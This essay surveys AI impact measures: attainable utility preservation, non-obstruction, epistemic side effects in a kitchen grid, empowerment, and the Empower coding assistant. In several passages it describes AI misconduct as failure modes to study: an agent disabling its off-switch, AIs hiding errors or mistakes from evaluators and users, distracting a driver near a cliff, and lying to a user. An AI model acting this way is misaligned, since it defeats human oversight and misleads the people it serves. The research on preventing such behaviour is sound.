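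Turner ran five tests of side effects and bad incentives, checking whether an agent would jam a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable an off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt or stop a pallet on its way to a worker. An ordinary agent failed the first three, and attainable utility preservation passed all five. Relative reachability, set up to match its original results, failed the off-switch and vase tests, but Turner argues that it would pass them with his baseline and a penalty for gains as well as losses. The experiments are therefore better evidence for those two choices than for counting goals instead of states.

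The off-switch test shows the reason to penalise gains as well as losses. An AI that nobody has switched off can pursue almost any goal better than one that is off, so disabling the switch raises nearly every Qᵢ. A penalty on losses alone would allow the AI to do this. But as Krakovna and colleagues note, penalising gains can also hold the AI back from changes people would like.

The penalty can also stop the AI from finishing its task. In Turner's grids, the trial ended when the robot reached its goal, so finishing removed all of its ability to pursue other goals and gave it a score of 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the robot never finished. The thesis also reports that the method worked in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules, without making the agents worse at their tasks.

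### When the AI's ability is a poor stand-in

The definition at the start of this section concerned what *you* could do with your money, whereas the penalty concerns what the AI could do. Turner used the AI's ability as a stand-in because people's abilities are much harder to calculate, and the two often change together. For example, smashing a vase makes it useless to both you and the robot.

The AI's attainable utilities can change differently from yours when the AI can do things that you can't. Suppose an AI locks your money in a safe and doesn't tell you the combination. Its attainable utilities hardly change because it can open the safe whenever it likes, but yours may fall a lot. The same is true if it sends the money to the moon and has a rocket good enough to get it back. Using the AI's attainable utilities as a stand-in for yours can also fail in the other direction. If the AI gives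 you some of its own money, it loses some of its ability and is penalized for helping you.

Turner's defence relies on a conjecture that AIs with the wrong goals cause catastrophes mainly by gaining power. If this is right, the penalty only has to stop the AI from increasing its own abilities and doesn't have to track yours closely. A designer can then safely say "paint the cars pink, but don't gain power". Assuming the conjecture, Turner gave the idea behind his method an 85 per cent chance of preventing catastrophe. It could still allow smaller harms like the locked safe. In a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he wrote that the formulas weren't exact enough to serve as an AI's explicit objective. One difficulty is deciding whether to preserve what people can achieve or what they believe they can achieve.

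Turner's early work on the method treated a reward function as the AI's goal, which he now calls a misconception. In training, a reward works more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the system. The trained system may not seek reward at all, so subtracting a penalty during training doesn't guarantee that it will aim for low impact. This is less of a problem when a program directly searches for the action with the highest score, as Turner's planning agents did. It also doesn't affect the definition of impact, which is based on people's goals rather than rewards.

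Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends the method to an assistant that can't see the whole state of the world. The assistant ranks five aims: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and, last, doing its task. The impact penalty is

penalty = (1/k) × Σ |expected uᵢ under current beliefs − expected uᵢ under predicted beliefs|

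where the sum runs over k auxiliary scores, u₁ to uₖ. If the assistant is 90 per cent sure that the off-switch works, and expects to be only 60 per cent sure after some action, that score contributes 0.3. Unlike Turner's Q, each uᵢ is the score of a state and not of the best future the AI could reach from it. The penalty therefore measures ability only if the designer picks scores that describe abilities, such as whether the switch works.

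The formula uses only the assistant's beliefs, not the person's. If one of the assistant's scores is "the money is in the house" and it hides your money in a drawer there, its beliefs about that score don't change, and neither does the penalty. The separate rule about truth covers only what the assistant tells you, so the assistant can follow it by saying nothing.

### Leaving people no worse off for any goal

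Turner later described a test that deals with people's abilities directly. An AI is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if switching it on leaves people no worse off for any goal in the set:

V(on, P) ≥ V(off, P) for every goal P in the set

V(on, P) is how well people would do with the AI running if P were their goal and they pursued it with the skill they actually have. V(off, P) is how well they would do with the AI off. To adapt one of Turner's examples, suppose you can choose doughnuts or toast with the AI off, but get pancakes whatever you choose with it on. The AI helps you if you like pancakes best and obstructs you if you prefer doughnuts or toast. But if the AI gave you a large sum of money and then shut down, it would count as helping with almost any goal, even two opposite ones, because money would be useful for both.

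If another AI would destroy the world anyway, an AI that kills everyone leaves people no worse off than they would be with it switched off, so it passes the test. Turner suggests comparing with ordinary conditions early in this century instead.

The main critique is that the test can rule out helpful advice. Suppose you don't yet know whether you'll want to retire by the sea or near your grandchildren, and you're about to buy a house that scores 100 for the sea and 40 for the grandchildren. An AI knows of another house that scores 99 and 90. If it tells you, you'll buy that one, which is sensible given your uncertainty. But if you turn out to want the sea, you'll be one point worse off than if the AI had been off. So the AI has to keep quiet to pass the test. The critic proposed comparing instead with a world where the AI is off but people know everything it knows, so that it would gain nothing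 by hiding information.

Turner replied that he meant non-obstruction as a way of understanding why people want AIs they can correct, not as a rule for an AI to follow. He said it was no more a method for building such AIs than Kepler's laws are a method for getting to the moon. His definition also allows small losses, probably including one point in a hundred. This is a fair defense of the concept, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the test to decide what an AI may do, since the better plan may set one goal back by far more than a point.

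### How much an AI has to know about human values

*Reframing Impact*, the opening essay of Turner's 2019 series, presents an impact measure as a safeguard that could work "without assuming anything about the objective". The commenter riceissa doubted that a value-based measure could do this, and argued that an AI needs a detailed understanding of what people want and how they see the world to tell whether an action has a high impact on them. An AI that lacks this understanding will either do nothing or make many mistakes, while one that has it could just do what people want, so it isn't clear what the measure adds.

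Matthew Barnett, another commenter, replied that the two uses of this knowledge differ in how much error they can tolerate. An AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal as hard as it can may cause a catastrophe, while a slightly wrong set of auxiliary goals may still give a usable penalty. In the vase example, the penalty still works if the designer forgets about flowers and lists only sweeping. Smashing the vase lowers the robot's total from 10 to 8, so the short route scores about 0.87, below the long route's 0.94. Language models have since made it much easier to supply rough knowledge of what people want, so this tolerance is more useful than it was in 2019.

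Turner answered that his definition describes why people find things important, and that his method needs no knowledge of their values. The success of random goals partly supports him. But he had built the grids out of crates, vases, people and off-switches, so any random goal was about the positions of things that matter. If the states of the grids had listed every molecule of air, most of each goal would have been about air. For more realistic settings, Turner expects the designer to use goals related to the task, such as handling vases, cleaning and making parts in a factory. Someone has to pick these goals. Someone also has to pick the goals for non-obstruction, because any AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI.

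The measure needs some knowledge of human values, and how much depends on the kind of loss. Turner distinguishes events that matter to almost anyone, such as losing money or being caught in an exploding solar system, from events that matter only to people with particular values. Measuring impact with random goals works well for the first kind, because money is a means to many ends, but much worse for the second. For example, if a cleaning robot throws out a shoebox of letters from your late father, nearly every random goal is affected only as much as it would be by the loss of any other old paper.

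## A kitchen with closed cupboards: impact on what people know

Suppose a robot cooks a meal in your kitchen while you are out, then puts the dishes away in a different cupboard. No dish is broken, and you could still reach all of them. Relative reachability gives no penalty, because the robot can still put the dishes anywhere it could before. The robot's attainable utilities hardly change either, since it knows where the dishes are. But when you come home and find the usual cupboard empty, you don't know where the dishes are.

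*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses the term in its title for changes to what people or other agents know or believe that aren't part of the AI's objective. The paper counts a belief as knowledge only if it is true, so an AI can destroy knowledge without changing anyone's beliefs. For example, if a robot moves the dishes without your knowledge, you still believe they are in their old place, but that belief is now false.

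### False beliefs, ignorance and unwelcome truths

An AI can create a *false belief* by telling someone something untrue, by doing something that an onlooker misreads, or by changing things in secret. For example, if someone eats the chocolate cake in your fridge without telling you, you still expect to have it after dinner.

*Ignorance* is the lack of a belief, rather than a false belief. If someone changes your password, you falsely believe the old one works until you try it. After that, you don't know how to get into your account. An AI can also make itself ignorant. A robot that clears a table by throwing everything over its shoulder no longer knows exactly where the things are.

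The remaining kind is an *unwelcome true belief*. Suppose Bob thinks that the mall is closed, and that it would be safe to go there if it were open. In fact it is open, and there is a pandemic. Bob's virtual assistant tells him that the mall is open, so he goes and gets infected. His new belief was true, but it led to harm because he still falsely believed that going was safe. True beliefs can also be unwelcome because they reveal a secret, such as a surprise party.

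McIlraith (2023), in a talk also titled *Epistemic Side Effects*, argues that these effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because they are harder to detect. People can see a broken vase, but they can't inspect each other's beliefs. If a passenger tells a driver to turn right, the driver may wrongly assume that the passenger has checked for cyclists, and they may not discover the mistake until the car hits someone.

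### Rewarding the robot for what the human can do next

The method for avoiding these effects builds on *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), in which an AI earns reward partly for how well others can expect to do after it has finished. Weights called caring coefficients set how much the others count. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with Alice, who loses 20 points if anyone walks on her flowers. With a weight of zero on Alice, the AI takes the shortest path, through her garden. With a weight of 1, it walks around. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces another person, Bob, to take the longer path.

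The 2021 method assumed that everyone could see the whole state of the world. In the kitchen, the robot can see everything, but the human can't see into closed cupboards or watch the robot work. The robot acts first and leaves, and then the human comes in. The robot's reward is

reward for each step before the last = α₁ × task reward

reward for the last step = α₁ × task reward + γ × α₂ × E[V(h, s)]

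V(h, s) is the total future reward the human can expect if the kitchen is in state s and the human has observed the history h. E averages this over what the human might want and how they might act. α₁ and α₂ are the caring coefficients for the robot and the human, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose the robot has moved the dishes to the corner cupboard. If you watched it move them, you go straight there, which takes, say, 10 steps. If you didn't, you try the old cupboard first and need 17. The history matters because a value based only on the kitchen's state would be the same in both cases. As Baisero and Amato (2021) explain in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, the history determines what a person will do, and the state determines how the world will respond. In the kitchen experiments, the history h is empty because the human sees none of the robot's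 work and acts on old beliefs.

The formula also rewards the robot for helping. If the designer only wants it to avoid harm, E[V(h, s)] can be capped at the human's expected total before the robot did anything. But capping the average lets gains for one goal cancel losses for another. Suppose the human is equally likely to want dishes or utensils, and both start 10 steps away. The robot rearranges the kitchen so that the dishes take 17 steps and the utensils 3. The average is still 10, so the robot gets no penalty. The 2021 version applies the cap to each possible person before averaging, so the 7 steps lost by someone who wants dishes still count, and the average loss is 3.5.

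### Five experiments

The kitchen is a small grid with an oven, a fridge, a corner cupboard and a cupboard on the right. Whoever takes an action loses one point. Klassen and colleagues compared their robot with one that considers only its own task and another that considers the human but assumes the human can see everything. The table shows the points the human loses because of the robot's actions, with −∞ meaning the human couldn't finish.

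| Robot | A: human wants dishes | B: human wants utensils | C: as A, but human checks one cupboard | D: wet floor | E: expired food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers what the human can see | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Considers only its own task | −7 | 0 | −∞ | −10 | −8 |
| Assumes the human sees everything | 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −8 |

In the first three experiments, the utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right one. The robot needs both to cook, and can put them away in either cupboard. It doesn't know whether the human will want the utensils or the dishes, so it assigns each a probability of 50%. In A and B, the human looks in the original cupboard first and then in the other.

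The task-only robot puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. In experiment A, the human wants the dishes and loses seven points. The robot that assumes the human sees everything puts it all in the right cupboard, which would be a shorter trip for a human who knew it was there. In experiment B, the human wants the utensils, looks in the corner first, and loses a point even though the utensils are now closer, entirely because the human didn't know about the move.

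The robot with the new reward puts each item back where it was, and loses four points by doing so. This also works in experiment C, where the human gives up after one cupboard. The robot didn't know the human would do this, but putting things back helps almost anyone who remembers where they were.

The robot's good behaviour depends on the weights, which were 1 for itself and 4.01 for the human. If the robot leaves everything in the corner, the human loses seven points half the time, or 3.5 on average. Multiplied by 4.01, that loss is about 14, far more than the four points the robot would save. If the human's weight were also 1, the four points saved would outweigh the human's loss of 3.5, so the robot would do better to leave the dishes in the wrong cupboard.

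In experiment D, the floor is wet. The human can't see this, but a warning sign stands halfway across the room. A robot that takes the shorter path knocks the sign down, and the human then slips and loses ten points. The robot with the new reward goes around the sign, which loses two points. The robot that assumes the human sees everything knocks the sign over, since a human who could see the water wouldn't need a sign.

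A fallen sign is a small physical change, and the robot could easily stand it up again. Knocking it over doesn't give the robot any power, so a penalty on gaining power wouldn't prevent the accident.

In experiment E, the human only needs the fridge, but the right-hand cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves that cupboard open, the human sees the food, can't tell that it has expired, and eats it. The human then loses three points for the time taken and five for getting sick. Only the robot with the new reward takes an extra step to close the door.

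This result is less comfortable than the others because the robot protects the human by keeping them ignorant. The food is still there, and the human may find it next week. A note on the door would be better, but the robot has no way to leave one.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals must sometimes withhold information. In one example, someone asks for a list of the available versions of a program. The assistant knows which versions will work with the person's other software but can't say so, so it does best by hiding the incompatible ones. If the assistant can send messages freely, there is always an equally good plan that hides nothing. But Emmons and colleagues add that real messages take time to read and can be misunderstood, so letting the assistant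 talk doesn't eliminate the problem.

How much the person loses also depends on what they know about the assistant. If they know that it hides only the versions that won't work, they can tell from the shortened list which ones will. Similarly, if they knew that the robot closes cupboards to hide bad food, they could take a closed door as a warning.

Withholding information can help a person even when the assistant could tell them everything. Emmons and colleagues imagine someone choosing between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 point or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary only says which setting is better. The simulated person makes more mistakes when less seems to be at stake. With the manual, they choose correctly about 73 per cent of the time when the better setting is worth 1 and almost always when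 it is worth 7, for an average of about 3.86 points. With the summary, the better setting always looks worth 4, the average of 1 and 7, and the person averages about 3.93 points. They understand less but do slightly better, so in this example the value-based conception favours the summary and the epistemic conception favours the manual.

### What the kitchen leaves out

Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand, and the outcome of every action in their tiny kitchen is certain. In a real home, the robot would have to work out what people want and how they will act. The earlier workshop paper, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022), suggests that the robot could sample possible human goals and simulate how someone with each goal would act. To do this, the robot would need to know what the person can observe. In the paper's safety questionnaire, Klassen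 and colleagues ticked the box for findings that rest on strong assumptions, lack tests on leading-edge tasks or depend heavily on settings. The experiments show that the method can work when the robot has a good model of the human, but they don't show that the robot could acquire such a model.

The reward also penalizes false beliefs only indirectly, when they lower the human's expected reward. Suppose the robot breaks a mug that your daughter gave you and secretly replaces it with an identical one. You drink your coffee as usual, so the penalty may be zero. Because the method doesn't represent beliefs explicitly, it also has trouble when a person's goal is to find something out, such as where an object is.

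Adding a model of beliefs would help with both problems, but the designer would still have to decide which false beliefs to penalise. Most people don't mind, for example, that many parents tell their children about the tooth fairy. Standard logical models of belief are also unrealistic, since they assume that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently advanced language model could instead predict what people would believe in a given situation. The 2024 follow-up by Alamdari and colleagues, set partly in a shared student kitchen, doesn't pursue this suggestion and still assigns value only to the state of the world.

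AI systems also differ from the kitchen because they now talk to people. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe people handing the work of forming and upholding their beliefs to an AI. For someone who does this, much of the history h consists of what the AI has told them.

### Protecting a driver's confidence

When the world changes, people's beliefs should usually change too. If your kitchen catches fire, you shouldn't go on believing that it is fine. So the AI shouldn't be penalised for every change it makes to people's beliefs, even though that rule might seem simpler. Klassen and colleagues also warn that AI systems that try to guide people's mental states could become oppressive, like a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting its readers.

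A narrower rule would keep constant only what people believe they can achieve. Turner's definition of impact leaves room for this reading, because "how well you can now expect to do" could refer either to your own estimate or to the truth. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, put the choice as a dilemma in a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*:

believed ability = the best E[u(X)] the person can get

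actual ability = the best u(X) the person can get

Here X is the world as the person pictures it, u is how much they value it, and E[u(X)] is their own estimate of how well things will go.

Preserving a person's estimate of what they can achieve leads to deceit, since the AI can keep the estimate high by misleading them. Turner replied with the example of a driver about to go off a cliff. If the driver keeps thinking, they will notice the cliff and lower their estimate, so the AI distracts them.

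Suppose the driver expects to be home in time for dinner, which is worth 10 points. If they notice the cliff, they turn round and get home late, so their estimate falls to 6. An AI that has to keep the estimate at 10 is penalised if the driver notices the cliff, but not if it distracts them, at least until the car goes over the edge. After that there is no estimate to measure, so the designer would have to specify separately that the driver's death counts as a loss.

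A different baseline helps only in part. If the AI compares the driver's estimate with what it would have been had the AI done nothing, it has no reason to distract a driver who would have noticed the cliff anyway. But if the driver wouldn't have noticed, the estimate without the AI stays at 10 until the fall. A warning lowers it to 6, so the AI is now penalised for giving the warning.

The same measure gives an AI an incentive to hide its own mistakes, and the incentive grows with the harm done. If the AI loses half your savings and tells you, your estimate of what you can afford goes down and the AI is penalized. It can avoid the penalty by showing you last month's balance, which leaves your estimate unchanged.

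A similar incentive exists in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models in which people compare outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when these people see only part of what the AI did. In one example, an AI installing software can hide error messages. An evaluator who sees no error may assume that nothing went wrong, so training favours hiding the errors.

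Lang and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the state of the world determines what the evaluator sees. If training on appearances produces behaviour that looks best but isn't, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best, then the AI will do at least one of two things. It may make people overrate its work more than they otherwise would, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may do worse work to keep people from underrating it, which they call overjustification. For example, a PhD student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

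They also ran small simulations. In one, the evaluator thought a log with no message about an installation had an even chance of hiding a failure. The AI still learned to hide errors, and the evaluator overrated its work by 1.5 points on average. Training that correctly modelled what the evaluator could see found the best behaviour in three of four tests, but not in this one. A successful installation with the errors hidden looked the same as any other success, so the evaluator's choices couldn't show how they felt about it.

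Wentworth's other option, preserving actual ability, avoids rewarding the AI for false confidence but is hard to define. For example, some people value the happiness of ghosts itself, not just their own belief that the ghosts are happy. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should preserve. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that people's values are about things in their own picture of the world, which may not match anything outside it. Many of these things do have a match, though. Even an alien could recognise the pattern that people call a tree, and the same is presumably true of dishes and cliffs.

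Turner accepted the dilemma and said his own method tries to avoid it by penalising behaviour that catastrophically disempowers people. An AI using this method wouldn't go out of its way to help, so it might leave the driver alone.

The kitchen robot's reward is based on the human's actual ability. It uses the human's history only to predict what they will do, and the state of the kitchen determines the outcome. A human who walks confidently onto a wet floor still loses ten points. In the driver example, if going over the cliff scores 0, an AI with this reward would give the warning, because 6 is better than 0.

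But the same reward allows lies that lead to good outcomes. Suppose Bob hears that the mall is open and asks his assistant whether to go. The assistant could tell him about the pandemic or say that the mall is closed. If he stays at home either way, both answers may earn the assistant the same reward, but if he tends to ignore health warnings, it earns more by lying.

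## A coding assistant that stops at decisions: human control measured in bits

The kitchen robot needed a list of things the human might want and a guess at how they would look for them. An assistant could do without both if it could measure how much control people have, regardless of what they use that control for. The best-known measure of this kind is empowerment, which the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it adds to what they could do.

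### Range minus unpredictability

Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that someone's actions could carry about what happens next:

empowerment = max over ways of acting of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

A is the action and S is the outcome. H(S) is the entropy of the outcomes, which measures the range of outcomes the person can bring about. H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once you know the action, which measures how unpredictable the action's result is. The maximum covers every way of choosing actions, not just the person's usual one.

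Suppose a lift has four buttons, each of which takes you to a different room. If you press them equally often, the outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing which button you pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so you have 2 bits of empowerment. When each action always leads to the same outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes you can reach. The table shows what happens, in bits, if an AI interferes with the lift.

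| What the AI does | Range | Unpredictability | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Refits every room | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Makes every button lead to the same room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the lift go to a random wrong room three times in ten | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| Rewires the buttons at random before each press | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Secretly swaps two buttons for good | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Refitting the rooms is the largest physical change here, but it doesn't change your empowerment. Two of the other changes reduce it to zero. One makes every button lead to the same room, so you know where you will end up but can't change it. The other makes the wiring random, so you may end up in any room but can't choose which.

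Empowerment depends partly on what you know. Suppose the AI rewires the lift before each press, but a screen shows the current wiring. You can read the screen and press the right button, so you have your 2 bits back. If the AI covers the screen, you drop to 0, although the lift works as before. Salge and colleagues state the general rule that knowing more about the state of the world never lowers a person's average empowerment. Empowerment can therefore measure some of the harm an AI does by hiding information from people.

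The secret swap doesn't change the measure, because each button still leads reliably to one room, and anyone who knew the wiring could go wherever they liked. But you don't know the new wiring, so if you want each room equally often, you end up in the wrong one half the time. You would probably work it out after a few trips, and the 2 bits describe the control you would have then.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a related measure has the same flaw. Goal revelation is the number of bits an onlooker learns about what a person wanted by watching what happens. In the paper's example, a person has one of two goals and reaches it nine times in ten. If someone swaps the connections, the person never reaches it. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits in both cases, because the wrong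 results distinguish the two goals as well as the right ones did. To detect the swap, a measure has to include people's goals in its definition and check whether they achieve them.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Siddharth Reddy and others with an earlier version of this point, about software that turns a user's signals into commands. Shuffling which key does what doesn't change the number of bits. Reddy and colleagues assume that people give more erratic commands when the controls make no sense, so they also reward the software when commands depend consistently on the situation. This might catch a lift with swapped buttons, but only after the lift has confused someone.

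In the 2005 definition, S is what the person later perceives. If you switch on a lamp in another town and never learn whether it lit, you have no empowerment over it. Later work on assistance mostly counts states of the world instead and assumes the person can see them. The same assumption led one of the kitchen robots to put the utensils where the human wouldn't look first.

### Assistants that raise human empowerment

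In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed a substitute for Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which tell fictional robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Their version uses the human's empowerment, the robot's empowerment, and the human's influence over the robot. A robot could follow it without understanding language.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned the part about the human into a training method. The assistant's reward is

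reward = general requirements + c × human empowerment

where the general requirements are things like avoiding collisions and c is a weight. Du and colleagues describe a person whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, but it would have to know where they were going. If it clears the hallway, the person can go wherever they want.

The test used a simulated person on a grid, shut in by blocks too heavy for them to move. The robot could move the blocks but didn't know the person's destination. It estimated the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different resulting positions. When the person started in the centre, with a block on each side, they reached their destination in all 100 trials.

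A robot that tried to guess the destination also succeeded every time if it had only two candidates and one was right. Its success rate fell to 55 per cent when the true destination wasn't among the candidates, and to 50 per cent when every square was a candidate. It failed by leaving a block on the destination. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no further evidence about where they wanted to go. The empowerment method avoided this but was slower, averaging 4.8 steps, compared with 2.57 for the guessing robot when one of its two candidates was right.

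Du and colleagues also ran an experiment with people playing a lunar-landing game. As a stand-in for empowerment, they used the spread of possible end positions, which takes less computation. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and players landed it more often.

Random simulation stops working when there are too many possible futures to sample. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced it with effective empowerment, which uses the person's actual behaviour instead of a maximum over all possible behaviour. Their assistant learns two predictors of the future, one that sees the human's latest action and one that doesn't. Its reward is

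reward = log [ P(future | situation, human's action) / P(future | situation) ]

In the lift, pressing the third button raises the chance that you end up in the third room from 1/4 to 1, a factor of 4, or 2 bits. The assistant gets a higher reward when the human's actions make more difference to what follows. It adds up these rewards over time, so it also prepares for later choices.

On harder versions of the grid, with five to ten blocks, this assistant did much better than the method of Du and colleagues, which did worse than moving at random. Myers and colleagues also tested their assistant in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. It scored 72, 8.4 and 91 points on three kitchen layouts, compared with 59, 6 and 69 for an assistant that acted at random. In one kitchen, it waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and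 then added another, following its partner's lead even though filling a second, nearly full pot would have finished a dish sooner.

Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period, high effective empowerment guarantees people a certain average reward. The proof assumes that what people might want is spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable, and that people tend to choose actions that are better for them. The last assumption excludes cases like the lift with swapped buttons, where the person confidently presses the wrong button. The experiments did not include real people.

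Basing the measure on actual behaviour brings back the problem of the working switch that nobody touches. If you take the lift to the same room every day, your effective empowerment is 0 even though all four buttons work, so by this measure you lose nothing if an assistant presses the button for you.

### Writing only the predictable code

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, built a coding assistant called Empower on this idea. Coding assistants often suggest a large block of code that starts well and then goes wrong, and programmers who accept it have to repair the part that rests on a mistaken guess. Empower is meant to write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a choice to make.

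The training method needs only finished programs, with no ratings from users:

1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate how probable each following token is, given the code so far. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time, and stop before the product falls below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write the program's own text up to that point and then stop.

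In symbols, the assistant learns to write the longest continuation for which

−log₂ P(continuation | code so far) < η

where η (eta) sets the threshold. With η at 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above about 0.80. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.50, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

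The connection with empowerment is that a predictable action can't carry much information:

I(next token; future text) = H(next token) − H(next token | future text) ≤ H(next token)

If the next token is nearly certain, its entropy is close to 0, and so is the programmer's effective empowerment in typing it. Ellis and colleagues estimate the entropy from the one continuation found in the program, and they admit this estimate is rough.

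The training data were 4,138 programming-contest problems with one attempted solution each. Another language model, Gemma, wrote the solutions, and nobody removed the ones that failed. The model that estimated the probabilities was given the code but not the problem, so a token counted as predictable only if the preceding code made it likely.

### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested three small models as assistants on 554 contest problems. A larger language model played the programmer. In each of up to 50 turns, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion, then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The alternatives included untrained assistants, some with a limit on the length of their suggestions, and assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. The table gives the share of problems solved.

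| Assistant | Simulated programmer | With Empower | With the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in every pairing, though its two-point lead in the fifth row is within the margin of error. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192 per cent over a trained alternative, but only the largest gap in the detailed results, 28.2 per cent against 9.7, is about that size. The other improvements over trained alternatives are smaller, starting at about 31 per cent.

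Empower also led on a score that accounts for the programmer's effort. A correct program scores 0.999 to the power of (0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written), and an incorrect one scores 0. For example, if the programmer read 1,000 suggested tokens and wrote 200, a correct program scores about 0.82.

Acceptance rate was a poor guide to usefulness. When the larger Llama model played the programmer, it accepted 54 per cent of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens and 32 per cent from Empower. But it solved 28.2 per cent of the problems with Empower and 15.6 per cent with the untrained assistant.

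Ellis and colleagues don't report how many problems the simulated programmer would have solved alone. Their results show that Empower is a better assistant than the alternatives, but not that the programmer is better off with it than working alone.

### Eighteen real programmers

In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, simulating either a player walking on a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual keys. They spent 25 minutes on the problem without help, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The assistants were Empower and a version of the same Llama model that lacked Empower's training and was limited to 20 tokens. The order was random, and neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

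Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using Empower more. If people had no preference, a result at least this favourable would happen about 1.5 per cent of the time. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Seventeen said they had to delete less of its output.

| Measured in use | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
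| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

This is good evidence that people prefer an assistant that interrupts less and writes less at a time, but weaker evidence that they prefer one that stops at decisions. Empower's suggestions were about half as long, so people may just have liked shorter suggestions. The simulations are some evidence against this explanation, because in them Empower beat assistants whose suggestions had a fixed short length.

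The threshold was also much looser in the user study. After a pilot, Ellis and colleagues set η to 4, which lets the assistant continue until the probability of the whole continuation falls to one in 16. It can therefore write past quite a few points where the programmer might have chosen differently.

The study didn't measure control directly. It didn't record who made the important choices in each program, or whether participants understood the final code. Participants had also worked on the problem for 25 minutes beforehand. They probably knew what they wanted to write by then, which is when an assistant that finishes your lines is most useful.

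### What a text editor leaves out

A text editor is unusually easy to control. When you press a key, the character appears, so the unpredictability of an action's result is close to 0. You can see the whole program, read each suggestion before accepting it, and delete what you don't like. The experiments therefore concern only the range of things a programmer can write, and don't test whether an assistant preserves people's control when its actions have uncertain or hidden results.

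Even the range covers only the program's text. You can choose every line of a program that handles bank payments and still not know what it will do when two payments arrive at once. Ellis and colleagues tested only contest problems, where a program reads input, prints an answer and affects nothing else.

They expect the method to extend to agents that predict when a person would take an action and take it for them, which removes the person's chance to check it first. If you renew your insurance every year, an agent could predict the renewal and make it without asking. In the year you meant to change insurers, you would find out after the policy had been renewed.

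The method also treats predictable choices as unimportant, though they often matter. Suppose the usual next line in a program makes a folder public, which could expose your customers' records. The assistant may write that line without stopping, because most programmers would write it, then stop to let you choose a variable name, because the name carries more bits.

### Bits don't measure stakes

Amodei and colleagues ran into this problem in 2016, when they considered using empowerment for the opposite purpose. They wanted a cleaning robot to stay out of positions where it could easily do damage. For example, it shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. One way to do this is to penalise the robot for its own empowerment.

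They concluded that this wouldn't quite work. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit, so the penalty for having it would be tiny. But if somebody nearby writes down everything the robot does, the robot's actions determine what is in the notebook, so the robot's empowerment is at its maximum. The penalty could also lead the robot to smash a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it.

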